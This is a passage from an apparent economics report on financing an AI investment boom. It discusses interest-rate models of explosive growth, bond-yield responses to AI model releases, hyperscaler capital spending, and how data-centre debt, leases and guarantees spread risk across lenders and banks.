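| Cost of an AI worker | Return after 25% depreciation | Growth savers would fund if θ = 1 | Growth savers would fund if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 126% | 124% | 62% |
| $30,000 | 68% | 66% | 33% |
| $60,000 | 32% | 30% | 15% |
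| $150,000 | 5% | 3% | 1.5% |

Expecting to be richer would therefore not stop people from funding explosive growth if AI workers were as cheap as Erdil and Besiroglu assume. If an AI worker cost $60,000, savers would fund it only if θ were no higher than 1. The extreme cases are hard to believe, though. Growth of 124% would require investing about 99% of output. Even the 33% growth in the second row would require investing 62%, well above China's record of 47%. Many households also have no spare income to invest, however high the return.

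Rapid expansion would also lower the return by making hardware more expensive. In the GATE model, the price of hardware rises roughly fivefold when the stock grows by 30% in a year. If a $15,000 AI worker cost $75,000 instead, the return would fall to about 24%, which is too low to support 30% growth even if θ were 1.

Other borrowers would have to compete with AI projects for capital. At an interest rate of 32%, nobody could profitably borrow to build a house or factory that returned 8% a year. Money would move from such projects to AI even if total saving stayed the same. A government with a large debt would also pay much more interest when it refinanced, although its tax revenue might be growing fast too.

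### Owners who save more as they get richer

The rule describes a typical household that shares in the growth, but in an AI boom many workers might lose income while the owners of capital grow very rich. *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2025, revised May 2026) therefore models workers and owners separately. Workers spend all their wages, while owners save a larger share of their income as their wealth grows, because they enjoy wealth itself as well as consumption.

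AI shifts income from workers to owners, so total saving rises. Lewis saw a similar process in earlier industrial revolutions, when profits took a larger share of income. In Caballero's model it changes the interest-rate rule to

required return = ρ + growth of owners' consumption − b × owners' consumption

where *b* measures how much owners enjoy wealth for its own sake. This is the earlier rule with θ equal to 1 and an extra term. While owners' consumption is growing fast, they require a high return. Once it is high and has stopped growing, they require a low one.

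The return on capital changes in three stages. At first firms use only ordinary machines, and each new machine adds less than the one before, so the return falls. Once there are enough machines to make AI workers worthwhile, firms add both together, and the return stops falling. Eventually shortages of data, computing power or organizational capacity prevent firms from using more AI workers, and the return starts to fall again.

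Because of the level stretch in the middle, the economy can settle in either of two stable states. One has little capital, no AI and a fairly high required return. The other has much more capital, as much AI as firms can use, and a low required return. In Caballero's numerical example, capital is about 3.5 times as large in the second state, and the return owners require falls from about 1.4% to about 0.5%.

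### High valuations that pay for their own justification

An economy in the low-capital state can reach the high-capital one if investors become optimistic together. The link between optimism and building is Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If investors value a data centre at $1.2 billion and it costs $1 billion to build, q is 1.2 and a builder gains by putting up another. In Caballero's model

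growth of capital = ψ × ln q − depreciation rate

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. In his example ψ is 3 and depreciation is 5%, so a q of about 1.02 just keeps the capital stock constant. For capital to grow by 30% a year, q would have to be about 1.12. If expansion were harder and ψ were only 0.5, q would have to be about 2.

The boom begins when investors come to expect the high-capital state. They bid up existing capital, so q jumps and firms start building. As AI workers replace human ones, income moves to the owners of capital, who save more of it. The required return stays high for a while because the owners' consumption is still growing, then drops sharply. Lower required returns make a given stream of profits worth more, which justifies the prices investors paid at the start.

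This works only if adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly, are moderate. If expansion is nearly free, builders add capital so quickly that valuations cannot stay far above replacement cost during the transition. If expansion is very expensive, high valuations lead to little new capital, and the economy does not reach the state that would justify them.

A loss of confidence can also stop the boom halfway, even if the technology has not changed. Valuations fall, firms stop building, and the capital stock shrinks back towards the low-capital state. Pessimism is then self-fulfilling, as optimism would have been if everyone had stayed confident.

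Caballero also shows how scarce finance could eliminate the high-capital state. Government deficits absorb some of the owners' saving. Lenders may demand wider spreads (extra interest over safe bonds) as AI companies use up their own cash. If chips become obsolete faster, each must earn back its cost in less time. All three raise the return that capital must earn before depreciation. In his numerical example, adding less than one percentage point to either the required return or the depreciation rate eliminates the high-capital state. If AI is productive enough, the low-capital state disappears instead, and continued investment no longer depends on optimism.

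Caballero chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the one-point margin is not an estimate for the real economy. He sets depreciation far below the roughly 25% that is realistic for AI chips, and he calls the paper a possibility argument. A bigger limitation is that growth stops in both stable states. In his example, moving from one to the other raises output by about 73%, roughly as much as two years of explosive growth would. The model shows how savers might finance a large one-time expansion at falling interest rates, but not that they would finance 30% growth year after year. During sustained growth, the owners' consumption would keep rising, and the growth term in the formula would keep pushing up the required return.

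### Saving when returns keep rising

*Data-Driven Automation* models an economy in which production generates data, the data make AI better at more tasks, and the improved AI raises output. The paper proves that output becomes infinite within a finite time if the saving rate stays above some positive minimum, whether that is 20% or 2%. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the useful result is that growth keeps accelerating for as long as the model's assumptions hold.

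The saving rate affects how long the explosion takes, but not whether it happens. Near the end, the paper's proof puts an upper limit on the time remaining, and halving the saving rate roughly doubles that limit.

The paper then lets households choose how much to save, using the same model of saving that gives r = ρ + θg. One might expect them to stop saving as they foresee enormous wealth, but the return on capital rises along with growth, and their saving rate settles at

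saving rate = 1 ÷ [(1 + η) × θ]

where η measures how much extra data raises the productivity of AI capital. With η at 0.2, the value in several of the paper's simulations, households save 83% of output if θ is 1, 42% if θ is 2 and 21% if θ is 4. A fast-growing East Asian economy has managed 42%.

This model is the best theoretical case that savers would supply enough capital for a growth explosion, but it depends on the return to capital rising without limit. It leaves out scarce electricity and slow chip factories, either of which would hold returns down in practice. It also assumes a single representative household that collects all the income and never has to trust a borrower.

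### Reading growth expectations from interest rates

The rule implies that long-term interest rates should already be high if investors expect explosive growth soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in an online post and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They add that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect explosive growth or fear extinction, while low rates would suggest that they do neither.

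When Chow and colleagues wrote, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

Chow and colleagues' argument depends on interest rates rising with expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that earlier cross-country comparisons found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real rates. Many of those comparisons used short-term rates or different measures of expected inflation. Chow and colleagues found that medium-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth was later faster.

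Even so, low long-term rates are only weak evidence that investors dismiss explosive growth, though they are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect it. Suppose a bond will pay $100 in 30 years, after adjusting for inflation. At a yield of 2.7%, it costs $45 today. If investors see a 20% chance that explosive growth will make them so rich that $100 will mean almost nothing to them, they will pay about $36, which raises the yield to only 3.5%. A 50% chance raises it to 5.1%.

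The real yield on 30-year US government bonds has risen from about 1.5% in early 2023. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, put it at 2.7% in May 2026. Yields would rise this much if investors went from ignoring explosive growth to giving it a chance of about 30%. But larger government deficits and changes in central bank policy could also explain the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe Federal Reserve policymakers debating how AI affects interest rates. In March 2026, Basil Halperin, one of the argument's originators, was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

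Critics also doubt that growth must make future money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms. A tenth television is worth little, but people might save eagerly for a not-yet-invented treatment that slows aging.

People might also save to own a share of the AI economy. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that households will control AI labor in proportion to their wealth when the technology arrives, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. Yet households accept lower returns on productive capital, because owning it brings a claim on future AI labor. High interest rates in this model would therefore not mean that savers were unwilling to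 fund investment.

### Bond yields around new AI models

Changes in yields when news about AI arrives are better evidence than the level of yields, which also reflects everything else in the economy. Andrews and Farboodi study US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They use windows of 15 or 30 trading days on either side of each date. Because the windows overlap, they use a regression to estimate how much yields typically change on each day before and after a release.

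Yields fell around the release of new AI models, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the decline lasted for about six weeks afterward. A fall of a tenth of a point saves a borrower $1 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models.

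To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With the shorter window, and after allowing for the number of bonds tested, a change as large as the real one would come up about 4% of the time. With the longer window it would come up about 13% of the time, so that result is not convincing.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news from bad using forecasts on the site Metaculus. The median forecast date for general artificial intelligence moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 but showed no reliable change around the 13. In the shorter window, a change as large as the one around the good-news releases would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The pattern held when they left out any one release, including the pair on March 14, 2023, days after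 Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields.

Under the simple rule, good news about AI should have raised yields, but they fell. If the rule is right, then after the average release investors either lowered their forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, assuming θ is 2, or lowered their estimates of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be a strange reaction to faster progress.

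Other explanations do not require investors to expect slower growth. In Caballero's explanation, AI enriches people who save a lot, which increases demand for safe bonds. Another is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against a US government default, which counts against that explanation.

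*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) reports that yields fell after releases of closed models, whose weights developers keep private, but rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open models to spread the gains more widely. The combined effect of all releases on yields may therefore be smaller than the effect of closed releases alone.

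The declines probably did not last long either. If each of 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a percentage point, the combined effect would have been three points. Long-term yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so either other forces raised them by more than three points or most of the declines faded. Oddly, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved systematically around the same releases. Andrews and Farboodi make a good case that bond investors pay attention to AI news, but the direction of the response is weak evidence of how much capital savers would supply.

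### What company investment implies about expected growth

Wachter and Wachter use the size of companies' investments to infer how productive managers think AI has become, assuming that managers invest only when they expect to at least break even.

They estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had $620 billion of AI capital in 2022. Using company forecasts and their own estimates for 2027, they put the firms' total investment from 2024 to 2027 at about $2.45 trillion. With a quarter of the capital wearing out each year, that is enough to replace it and leave the firms with 2.7 times their initial capital. In the model, the best amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, so managers must believe that AI has become 2.7 times as productive.

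Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output after 2030 | Total GDP gain from AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

The abstract, results and conclusion give a range of GDP gains from 5% to 58%, but the introduction puts the top case at about 40%. The 58% figure fits the rest of the calculation: AI starts at 3.1% of the economy, and three 2.7-fold increases multiply its output by nearly 20, which adds almost 60% to GDP. The introduction may have mistakenly used AI's share of output in that case. Even a 58% gain averages less than 9% a year, far below explosive growth.

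None of this can show whether finance is limiting investment, because Wachter and Wachter assume that wages and financing adjust without friction. In their model, global investors supply as much money as AI companies want at a fixed return of 15%.

The assumption also affects the estimated size of the jump. In the model, if the required return had risen from 15% to 20% while the companies were building, the same spending would imply that productivity had increased 3.2 times. If it had fallen to 10%, the implied increase would be only 2.2 times. Companies that could not raise all the money they wanted would also invest less than their beliefs justified, so the method would underestimate those beliefs.

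The spending may instead reflect a bubble, or a race in which each company builds as if it will win most of the market. To allow for a race, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately. The implied jump ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so more than one company has high expectations. They could still be in a race, because every company could be overestimating its share of future sales. The managers of Britain's railways made a similar mistake in the 1840s.

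Wachter and Wachter infer growth after 2030 from share prices. S&P 500 shares pay annual dividends worth 1.06% of their price, so investors who want a return of about 8% a year after inflation must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. The model can match that growth if a new jump in AI productivity has a 4% chance of arriving each year. The 7% figure probably overstates growth in the whole economy, because American companies also return cash by buying back shares, which lets the dividend on each remaining share grow faster than total profits.

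### Safe interest rates and the price of risk

Wachter and Wachter also calculate how rare jumps would affect interest rates. If AI comes to dominate the economy and people are moderately averse to risk, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6% to 4.2%. Faster growth would normally raise it much more, but nobody knows when the next jump will come, so people save as a precaution. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 0.4% to 3.5%, so the total return on shares almost doubles, from 4.0% to 7.7%.

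In their model, this total always equals impatience plus average growth, however much people dislike risk. So r = ρ + θg still holds for the return on wealth as a whole, with θ equal to 1. Greater aversion to risk lowers the safe rate and raises the premium on shares by the same amount. Savers who expect to be rich still want a high return, but they demand it more from companies than from the government.

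In a later paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca reaches a more extreme version of this result. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, but the premium on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Governments could then borrow almost for free, while anyone selling shares to build a data centre would have to offer investors an expected return of more than 20% a year.

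## How the AI build-out has been financed since 2023

In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI companies can raise as much money as they want at a fixed return. In practice, the companies financing the AI build-out have had to find lenders, landlords and shareholders. The largest relied mostly on their own profits until late 2025, but in 2026 they became some of the heaviest borrowers in the American bond market.

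### What the largest builders spend

A few very large cloud-computing companies, known as hyperscalers, build most AI data centres. The five largest are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. According to Wachter and Wachter, their combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) was $155 billion in 2022 and is projected to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

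Newer forecasts are slightly higher. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) added up the companies' own forecasts at the end of October to get $720–740 billion without Oracle. Including the roughly $50 billion Oracle had planned for its latest financial year would bring the total for the five to $770–790 billion. The research firm TrendForce also counts the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, it expects all nine to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% in a year, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027.

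The $755 billion is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 0.6% for the same companies in 2022. But these companies build all over the world, and some of the money goes into other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI put spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking inside the United States at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. The companies' totals also leave out many data centres that other firms build and rent to them.

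The five companies' spending is only about 0.6% of world output, against 24% for the planner in the GATE model.

### Comparison with earlier infrastructure booms

Van Nieuwerburgh compares the AI build-out with four earlier American ones:

| Build-out | Period | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
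| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI data centres (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |

The last row starts from the cost of a 200-megawatt campus. The building costs $2.2 billion, the power connection $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Developers have announced plans that could add 200 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, equivalent to a thousand such campuses, which would cost $8.2 trillion. That is 2.8% of GDP when spread over eight years, with GDP growing 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The share is 3.6% in another version of the paper.

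Unlike the first four rows, which show money already spent, the last row shows plans. The United States has about 50 gigawatts of data centres and another 36 under construction, so the plans would multiply the present stock several times. If companies build only half of what they have announced, the average falls to 1.4%, between the figures for electrification and the highways. But the calculation counts each chip only once, even though equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost and companies will have to replace much of what they install in 2026 before 2032.

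*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) makes the build-out look smaller by comparing the rise in investment with that in earlier booms. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published the bulletin in January. American spending on data centres and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. The rise was similar to that of the shale oil boom of the 2010s and half as large as the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Investment rose more than five times as much in Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's later mining boom.

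Aldasoro and colleagues expected data-centre spending to rise from 0.5% of GDP to between 0.8% and 1.3% over five years. If Epoch AI's measure is comparable with theirs, spending passed the top of that range within months. It is still far below the 7% of GDP that Britain invested in railways in 1847.

### From cash flow to bonds

The hyperscalers first paid for their expansion out of profits, as the owners of the early cotton mills had. A company's operating cash flow is the money its business brings in after running costs, and its free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. A company with an operating cash flow of $100 billion that invests $60 billion has $40 billion left to save or return to shareholders. If it doubles its investment while its operating cash flow grows by 20%, both reach $120 billion and nothing is left. It must then fund any further increase in investment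 from savings or from lenders and outside investors.

The hyperscalers were unusually well placed to start this way because they were very profitable and had much less debt than other American companies. But capital expenditure that doubles in a year soon outgrows the cash generated by even a fast-growing business. Aldasoro and colleagues found that free cash flow was already shrinking at some of the companies in 2025.

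The simplest way to borrow more is to sell bonds. Credit-rating agencies rate all five of the largest builders as investment grade, meaning they seem very likely to repay. These ratings let the companies sell large amounts of bonds to cautious buyers such as insurers.

The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026 is the first to include a section on this borrowing. Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes its main figures in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 up to October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Advanced computing's share of investment-grade bond issues by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% to about 31%. Outstanding public debt of this kind exceeded $1.1 trillion, so borrowers had issued much of it within the past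 year.

At the same pace, issuance for the whole year would total about $816 billion, which is consistent with the forecast of more than $800 billion in EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

The $816 billion of borrowing is more than the five companies' capital expenditure, but this does not mean that debt now pays for nearly all of the building. The borrowers include data-centre developers as well as hyperscalers. Some of the new debt probably replaces old debt, and companies often borrow well before they spend. The total debt on the balance sheets of the seven largest AI firms (the five builders plus the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom) is also only around $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it passed that level by the middle of 2026, while Fed Governor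 Michael Barr said in a November 16 speech that it would do so before the end of the year.

### Loans from private credit funds

Many data-centre developers have weaker finances than the hyperscalers, and their projects carry risks that bond buyers dislike, such as a late power connection or dependence on one tenant. Private credit funds specialize in lending to such borrowers. They raise money from large institutions, usually lock it in for four to eight years, and negotiate each loan directly with the borrower. They normally hold the loan until the borrower repays it, so they can tailor the terms to a single project.

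Aldasoro and colleagues report that private credit loans to AI companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit. The average AI loan was $169 million, compared with $90 million for other borrowers. About a fifth of the funds had made at least one AI loan, but these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending.

The funds charged AI borrowers 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate and other borrowers 6.1 points. Aldasoro and colleagues see a contradiction between lenders treating AI as an average risk and shareholders paying for extraordinary profits. In their view, either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were expecting too much profit.

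The contradiction is weaker than it looks. The data include any borrower in AI, "big data" or cloud technology, and a loan of $169 million would pay for only a tiny part of a gigawatt campus. Many of these borrowers are probably medium-sized software firms rather than the large companies whose shares have soared. A lender also gains nothing from a borrower's extraordinary profits, so it cares mainly about whether the borrower can repay.

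Forecasters expected private credit to be the main lender. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that meeting the hyperscalers' computing needs from 2025 to 2028 would cost $2.9 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the bank expected about 60% of this to come from equity, much of it the hyperscalers' own money, and 40% from debt. Private credit would supply $800 billion of the debt, corporate bonds $200 billion, and securities backed by data-centre income $150 billion.

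Bonds have already supplied much more than the $200 billion Morgan Stanley forecast for four years. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account of the Fed's report, adds that investment-grade technology companies issued most of the $680 billion, which is at least $340 billion in ten months. Private credit may also have exceeded its forecast, but the Fed finds private deals hard to measure.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

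The largest single financing of 2025 covers about $30 billion of the cost of Hyperion, a data center campus of about 2 gigawatts that Meta is building in Louisiana. The deal, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes in detail, involved a private credit firm, a bond issue, a lease and a guarantee.

Meta sold 80% of the project to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion and kept the other 20%. The campus now belongs to a joint venture called Beignet, which works through special-purpose vehicles. These companies exist only to hold particular assets and debts, and are legally protected if an owner goes bankrupt. In October 2025 the venture borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds, so the owners' stakes cover only about a tenth of the cost.

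Investors lent 90% of the price of an unfinished building, which few would normally do. They agreed because Meta will be the tenant and has promised to protect them if it leaves. The rating agency S&P Global graded the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

The bonds mature in 2049, but Meta did not want to commit to one building for that long. It agreed to five successive four-year leases, starting when the campus opens in 2029, and it may give up some or all of the space at each renewal. If it does, the venture sells that part of the campus. Under a residual-value guarantee, Meta must pay the difference if the sale price is below an agreed minimum.

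Suppose that in 2033 the venture still owes $24 billion and Meta has guaranteed a sale price of the same amount. These figures are invented, but they show who would bear a loss:

| What happens in 2033 | Meta | Blue Owl's investors | Bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta renews the lease | Pays rent for four more years | Keep their stake | Receive payments out of the rent |
| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $28 billion | Gets $0.8 billion | Get $3.2 billion | Get their $24 billion |
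| Meta leaves and the campus sells for $14 billion | Pays $10 billion | Get nothing | Get their $24 billion |
| The campus sells for $14 billion and Meta cannot pay | Defaults | Get nothing | Get $14 billion and lose $10 billion |

Meta bears most of the risk in this deal, much as if it had borrowed the money itself. Bondholders lose money only if the campus is worth little and Meta is in serious financial trouble, but a collapse in demand for AI could cause both at once.

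Under American accounting rules, Meta does not record the later leases or the guarantee as debt, although it will have to either pay the rent or honor the guarantee. In exchange, Meta pays higher rent to cover more expensive borrowing. The bonds pay 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, and the extra interest comes to more than $5 billion over their life.

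Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepted this cost to protect its credit rating and its share price, because investors value it as a software company that needs little capital. The sums are plausible, since a 1% fall in the value of a company worth more than $1 trillion would cost its shareholders more than $10 billion. But the deal was public, and investors could have added the commitments to Meta's reported debt themselves, so the benefit to Meta depends on how many of them look only at the reported figure.

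The $30 billion also seems to leave out most of the computing equipment. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power for 2 gigawatts cost about $26 billion, and the equipment inside costs another $56 billion. He describes this arrangement as common. Hyperscalers buy the short-lived chips with their own money, and outside lenders finance 70% to 80% of the longer-lived buildings. Lenders get the safer assets, although a building designed for one generation of chips may be expensive to adapt for the next.

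### Three trillion dollars of promises

Meta's lease and guarantee are off-balance-sheet commitments, which bind a company but which it does not record as debt. The Fed added up such commitments at the seven firms. Lichtenberg reports more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for an agreed amount of something, such as electricity, whether or not it uses it.

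These commitments have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, but the Fed warns that comparing the two totals directly exaggerates the commitments. Debt is what a company owes now, while the $3 trillion adds up payments over many years without discounting them. For example, a lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years, with the first payment due in four years, adds $20 billion to the Fed's total. At an interest rate of 5%, the company could cover it by setting aside about $10.8 billion today. The Fed also counts guarantees at the most the companies could have to pay, which they would owe only if every guaranteed asset became worthless. A guarantee may never cost them anything.

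Many of the commitments still matter to lenders because they support other companies' debt. A developer with no track record can borrow to build a data centre once a hyperscaler has signed a long lease. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no public credit ratings, often get computing power through hyperscalers for the same reason, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes this as, in effect, renting the larger companies' creditworthiness. This solves an intermediation problem, because the lender needs to assess only Microsoft or Meta, which it knows well, instead of a young company with large losses. But if the young company fails, the hyperscaler is left paying for a building it may not need.

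Chip designers give similar help to companies that borrow against chips. Suppose a small cloud company buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan. At the recent rate of improvement, 49% a year, new chips with the same computing power would cost about $4.5 billion two years later. If the company has repaid $2.5 billion by then and defaults, the lender is owed $5.5 billion and holds chips worth at most $4.5 billion. A guarantee from the chip designer can cover the shortfall of at least $1 billion.

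Lenders have long financed aircraft this way, but aircraft keep their value much longer than chips. The guarantee would also be least reliable if demand for AI collapsed, because many borrowers would default together and the chip designer would face claims on old chips while sales of its new ones were falling.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Barr said that hyperscalers and chip designers held more than $100 billion of such investments in AI developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent computing from the same suppliers. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) summarizes the speech.

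In a simple case, a chip designer pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer. The developer spends the $10 billion on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The designer gets its money back and reports sales of $10 billion and a profit of $7 billion. In effect, it has exchanged chips for shares. The shares may be worth far more than the chips if the developer prospers, but if it fails, the designer loses the $3 billion it spent making the chips and never collects the $7 billion it reported as profit.

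A chip designer that finances its own customers can fund useful projects that banks would refuse. It knows its customers' technology and plans better than most lenders do, so it may be a good judge of which customers deserve money. But the resulting sales are poor evidence of demand, because the supplier provided the cash. In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, then lost billions when many of those customers went bankrupt.

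The $100 billion is small relative to the suppliers' own resources and is only about a seventh of what the five largest builders plan to spend in 2026, but it is essential to some of the companies that receive it. As Barr pointed out, these companies will eventually have to replace it with revenue from customers.

### Selling shares

An AI developer that loses money may be unable to pay the interest on a large loan. Developers have therefore raised much of their money by selling shares privately to funds, wealthy investors and suppliers. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to offer its shares to the public.

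Filing to go public doesn't raise money, and in the offering the company receives cash only from the new shares it sells. But a public listing lets investors resell their shares on a secondary market, as Dutch East India Company shareholders could, which may make them more willing to finance an AI developer with no profits.

Selling new shares reduces the fraction of the company that existing owners hold. If a company worth $900 billion sells $100 billion of new shares, its old owners keep 90% of a company that now has $100 billion more to invest. They gain only if the company turns that money into something worth more than $100 billion.

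Aldasoro and colleagues thought selling shares was a poor option for the big builders at the start of 2026. AI share prices were volatile, companies could sell new shares only during short favorable periods, and owners would have to give up part of their future profits to fund slow, capital-heavy projects. This is a little surprising because high share prices should make selling new shares a cheap way to raise money, as in Caballero's model. Managers may have believed their shares were still underpriced, or feared that selling them would suggest they were overpriced.

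Shareholders have paid for much of the build-out, because a company that reinvests its cash flow instead of paying dividends or buying back shares is using its shareholders' money. This is why Morgan Stanley could expect 60% of the cost to come from equity without companies issuing many new shares. Shareholders would therefore bear a large part of the losses if the data centres earned too little, as railway shareholders did after Britain's Railway Mania.

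### Where losses would fall

Lenders hold the rest of the risk, and it is hard to trace. According to Lichtenberg, the riskier debt and shares in data-centre projects belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles. Many savers therefore have money in data centres through a pension or life insurance policy without knowing it.

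Banks lend both to the builders and to some of those other lenders. The Fed puts the largest American bank holding companies' exposure to large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and electric utilities at close to $1 trillion. This total shows how widely the build-out reaches into the banks' business, but expected losses are far smaller. A utility could still sell electricity to other customers if a data centre closed, and Microsoft could repay its loans even if its AI projects failed.

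Barr was less concerned about such direct losses, because he thought the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had plenty of capital. He worried more about hedge funds, which often trade with borrowed money. If AI shares fell sharply, lenders could force these funds to sell quickly, which would push prices down further. According to 樊, hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. Barr also warned that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse, since investors who cannot tell who will bear the losses may avoid everyone.

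In the New York Fed's small autumn survey of market professionals, 20 of 23 (87%) named AI among the main risks to the financial system, up from 10 of 20 (50%) in the spring. EconoTimes notes that they cited overpriced shares as well as doubtful returns on data centres.

The wider economy could suffer even if the banks did not. Aldasoro and colleagues find that GDP growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after earlier investment booms ended than during the booms. The largest drop followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. They also find little sign that booms raised growth over the next five years. Their sample has only about half a dozen booms, most of them in oil, mining or property, and five years is too short to test Perez's claim that new infrastructure brings benefits over decades.

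## Whether financing is setting the pace of AI investment

Builders of AI data centres raised record sums in 2026, but they might have built more if money had been easier to get. Finance is the binding constraint only if more funding would by itself bring more computing power into use. As of late 2026, the evidence differs sharply between strong and weak borrowers.

### What AI companies pay to borrow

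The table compares how much borrowers paid above safe interest rates in the autumn of 2026. The figures for Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle come from a Chinese broker's report, *AI投融资跟踪半月报* (姚 and 丁, 2026), and the market average comes from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). The figure for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, is the yearly price of insuring its debt against default, and comes from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026).

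| Borrower | Extra cost a year, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, new dollar bonds | 0.6 |
| Average investment-grade American company | Just under 0.8 |
| Alphabet, new euro bonds | 1.02 (0.84 in May) |
| Oracle, new dollar bonds | 2.91 |
| CoreWeave, default insurance | 12.7 |

For the largest companies, the recent rise in borrowing costs is too small to change many building decisions. Jeffrey Papai, a trader at Goldman Sachs, estimated that spreads on AI companies' debt had widened by more than half a percentage point in a year, according to 卜 (2026), *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”*. A gigawatt data centre costs about $44 billion. If its builder borrows 35% of that, half a point adds $77 million a year in interest. The $30 billion of computing hardware inside loses about $7.5 billion in value in the first year, so a builder that can bear that loss can also bear the wider spread.

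Borrowing costs much more for a company like CoreWeave than for Microsoft. Suppose such a company borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips and pays 12.7 points over the safe rate. The extra interest is about $1 billion a year, or two-fifths of the $2.5 billion in value that the chips lose annually. Many projects that would be profitable for Microsoft would lose money at that rate.

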